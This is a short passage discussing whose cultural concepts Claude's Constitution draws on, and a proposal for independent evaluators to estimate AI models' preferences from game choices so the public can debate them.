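In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects its general-access Claude models to draw on human concepts by default, partly because they are trained on human text. Societies contribute unevenly to that text, which leaves open whose concepts the models draw on. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, adds that models shaped by such constitutions may reflect the cultural perspectives of the specific groups who write them.

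Published principles also don't show how a model will act when those principles conflict with each other or with a user's interests. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that independent evaluators estimate models' preferences from their choices in games and compare them with people's. The results would give the public something specific to debate, such as how much an agent should sacrifice for strangers. An agent that sets prices might need different preferences from one that distributes public benefits.
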